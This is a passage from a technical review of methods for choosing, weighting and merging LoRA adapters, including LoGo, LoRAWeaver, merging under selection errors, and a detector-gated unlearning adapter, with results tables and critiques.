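In all rows but the first, the researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar questions. With the paraphrase loss, the boxes flag far more anatomy and nutrition questions than the Mahalanobis distance does and raise fewer false alarms. Without this loss, they mostly do worse than the distance. The boxes are therefore only useful with the change in training, so a developer could not simply add them to an existing adapter. Shrinking the boxes doesn't solve this, because with ordinary training and Δ = 0.2, they flagged 84%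 of anatomy questions but also 64% of reworded medical ones.

When unfamiliar questions are rare, even a 3% false alarm rate can make half the alarms false. If 50 of 1,000 questions were about anatomy and the rest were reworded medical questions, the boxes would flag roughly 28 of each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one small model and few random seeds. They also did not measure whether the model would have answered the flagged questions wrongly.

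A program could also use boxes to choose an adapter. It would store a set of boxes for each adapter, activate the adapter whose boxes contain the input, and use the base model if no box contains it. Wu and colleagues used only one adapter, so they did not try this.

### Choosing among hundreds of adapters

Lee and colleagues' method, LoGo, chooses adapters without training examples. They trained 260 adapters, each on a different language task. For a new input, the program attaches all of them and runs the model once. In the last block, it computes each adapter's output at the input's last token, oᵢ = BᵢAᵢh, where h is the signal entering the adapted matrix. The adapter's score sᵢ is the norm of oᵢ. A second version applies a softmax to oᵢ and uses one divided by the entropy of the resulting probabilities, so a more concentrated output scores higher.

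The program keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and gives each the weight

wᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

where the sum runs over those 20. It then generates the answer with the weighted sum of their outputs. If it kept only two adapters, with scores of 6 and 3, their weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. Unlike a fixed merge, the mixture changes with every input.

The table gives average scores with Llama-3.1-8B. "Text similarity" selects the 20 adapters whose training texts most resemble the input and averages them equally.

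| Tasks | No adapter | Text similarity | Best one by norm | Top 20 by norm | Top 20 by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 27.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Describing structured data | 46.4 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Questions from memory | 40.4 | 43.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| Language inference | 34.0 | 37.8 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 37.2 |

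LoGo does about as well as text similarity, so it is useful when the adapters' training texts are unavailable. But using only the adapter with the largest norm was worse than using none on three of the five groups. On the reasoning tasks, the single adapter scored five points higher than merging several, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to conclude that merging consistently beats choosing one.

The norm of an adapter's output is a weak guide to choosing an adapter because it measures only how much the adapter could change the answer. If an adapter changes the model's activations by Δz, the loss changes by approximately ∇L · Δz, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. This value can lie anywhere between −‖∇L‖ ‖Δz‖ and ‖∇L‖ ‖Δz‖, so an adapter with a large norm could raise the loss as much as it could lower it.

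One of Lee and colleagues' examples suggests that this happens in practice. Two inputs asked for descriptions of restaurants from a list of attributes. The pool contained an adapter trained on the dataset these inputs came from, but for both inputs the top five adapters were for building stories and processing biographies. Some of the same biography adapters also ranked in the top five for sorting words alphabetically, so they may produce large outputs for most inputs.

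### Size and direction

In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) compare directions instead. For each adapter, they run 20 of its training examples through the base model, average the signals that reach a layer, and apply BA to the average. They then give a new input a high score for that adapter if the input's BAx points in the same direction as this result.

Suppose adapter 1's output on its training examples points along (1, 0) and adapter 2's points along (0, 1). For a new input, adapter 1 returns (1, 0.2) and adapter 2 returns (3, −1). Choosing by norm selects adapter 2, whose output is about three times as large. But the cosine similarity between each output and that adapter's training direction is 0.98 for adapter 1 and −0.32 for adapter 2, so choosing by direction selects adapter 1.

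The method selects three adapters in this way separately for each adapted matrix. When D Souza and colleagues replaced direction with norm in their method and changed nothing else, the average score on 48 tasks fell by 13.3 points. The next table compares complete methods on the same tasks, using two Llama 2 models from 2023. Each cell gives the score with every adapter available, then the score after removing the adapter trained on the task being tested.

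| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LoGo, norm | 46.0 / 45.6 | 50.9 / 49.8 |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 / 47.7 | 56.9 / 54.5 |
| Trained text retriever | 52.1 / 46.0 | 54.6 / 47.0 |
| Correct adapter, known in advance | 58.2 | 62.7 |

Removing the correct adapter lowers LoGo's score by about one point or less, so that adapter can't have contributed much to the score. LoRAWeaver chooses adapters better but still scores six to eight points below a program that is given the task.

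Tasks can be easier to recognise from text than from activity. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) compare each query with sample queries from known tasks, then use the adapters that did best on the most similar tasks. When the pool contained adapters for the task, this method reached 101.2% of the score obtained with the correct adapter. Failures are harder to recognise from text, because a question that the supplied documents can't answer may have exactly the same wording as one that they can.

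LoGo and LoRAWeaver also make the weights of the selected adapters sum to 1. This makes sense if every input needs an adapter, but most inputs to a reliable classifier are ordinary and need none, so a selector for failure adapters would have to include the base model among its options.

Latency would be a smaller problem. LoGo's first pass takes about 0.005 seconds per adapter, or 1.3 seconds for all 260, compared with 0.06 seconds for a pass without adapters. On the reasoning tasks, a complete answer took 2.1 seconds on average instead of 0.5. LoGo makes this first pass only once per input, so the delay matters less for long answers. With two or three failure adapters, the pass would add only 0.010 to 0.015 seconds.

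### When the selector picks wrongly

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured how selection errors affect performance. They trained a separate adapter on each of 15 research papers and asked the model questions about the papers. The model did better with the correct adapter for every question than with a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. When a text-similarity search picked the adapter, the model did worse than with the single shared adapter, because selection errors outweighed the benefit of specialising.

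One remedy is to merge the three most likely adapters. Back and colleagues compared several merging rules. The best, TIES, raised the score to about the level of the shared adapter, but not to the level reached by selecting the correct adapter.

They repeated the comparison on long documents, with an adapter for each section. The table gives word overlap with reference answers for NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and accuracy for QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about articles).

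| Method | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 13.1 | 16.4 | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| One adapter for the whole document | 27.1 | 25.8 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| One section's adapter | 20.0 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Three sections' adapters, merged | 22.4 | 21.2 | 42.4 | 46.3 |

Merging recovers about a third of the loss on NarrativeQA and all of it on QuALITY. Selection errors cause only part of the loss, since some NarrativeQA questions need information from several sections. Using adapter activity to select adapters didn't help. On QuALITY with Llama, a selector that scores adapters by the size of their output reached 35.6% when it picked one adapter, below the 37.8% for text similarity.

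Merging more adapters makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds interference. To measure the interference alone, Back and colleagues merged the adapters for one to five papers and asked questions only about those papers. Scores were highest with one adapter and fell with each one added, so a program should merge only as many as the uncertainty about which one is right requires.

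*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) uses more adapters when the selector's confidence is low and fewer when it is high. On harder or more ambiguous inputs, accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for a fixed number of adapters with the same average computation. Using disagreement between the adapters to detect unfamiliar inputs raised AUROC only from 0.640 to 0.668. Calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 17.5% to 18.6%, so the method improves reliability a little at best.

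### A detector that controls one adapter

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, use a separate detector to control how strongly an adapter acts. Unlearning means making a model stop answering from data that someone has asked its developer to remove. Gao and colleagues train an adapter to give random or "I don't know" answers to questions about that data, then compute each layer as

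z = Wx + w(input) · BAx

where w is close to 1 when the input resembles the data to be forgotten. The detector is a version of RoBERTa-large trained on that data. It combines the Mahalanobis distance with similarity to individual examples, using signals from all its layers.

Removal requests arrive one after another, and a single adapter handles all of them. To protect earlier removals, the training loss includes 0.1 · ‖B_oldᵀB_new‖², which pushes the new columns of B to be perpendicular to the old ones. On a user query classification task, accuracy on the categories the model should still know was 97.0% with this term and 21.8% without it.

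The system worked well on questions about invented authors. After three requests, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the authors to be forgotten fell from 85.3% to 15.5%, while its accuracy on other invented authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. The detector distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. It added 5.6% to computation at inference, but this overhead should grow with the number of requests because every input passes through a separate version of the detector for each one.

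Gao and colleagues also tried turning the adapter fully on or off instead of varying its strength. On science questions, this raised accuracy on the subjects the model was meant to forget from 9.3% to 38.0%, and barely changed accuracy on retained subjects. A better cutoff might have closed some of this gap. The published formula for the strength, w, applies a sigmoid to a number that is never negative, so w can't fall below 0.5. Either the code differs from the formula, or the adapter does little harm to other questions at half strength.

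An adapter that declines to answer when a detector triggers it is close to what failure handling needs. But this detector is built with examples of what it should catch. A developer has no examples of the unknown classes that will turn up later, and would have to detect them by how they differ from familiar data.

### Selecting by failure source

These systems flagged unfamiliar questions, selected adapters for tasks or documents, or controlled a single adapter, but none selected among adapters for different sources of failure.

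Selecting an adapter may be unnecessary for images from unknown classes. If a selector can reliably identify these images, the program can reject them immediately without running the outlier adapter. Selection makes more sense for corrupted images, because the corruption adapter classifies more of them correctly.

A program could also use adapter activity to set Zhu and Zhang's mixing weight *a* for each image instead of fixing it at 0.5. A truck in fog resembles both the distorted images and the outliers, so it might activate both adapters about equally and leave *a* near 0.5. The mixture would then change most on images that clearly resemble only one of these groups, where the fixed merge probably makes fewer mistakes anyway.
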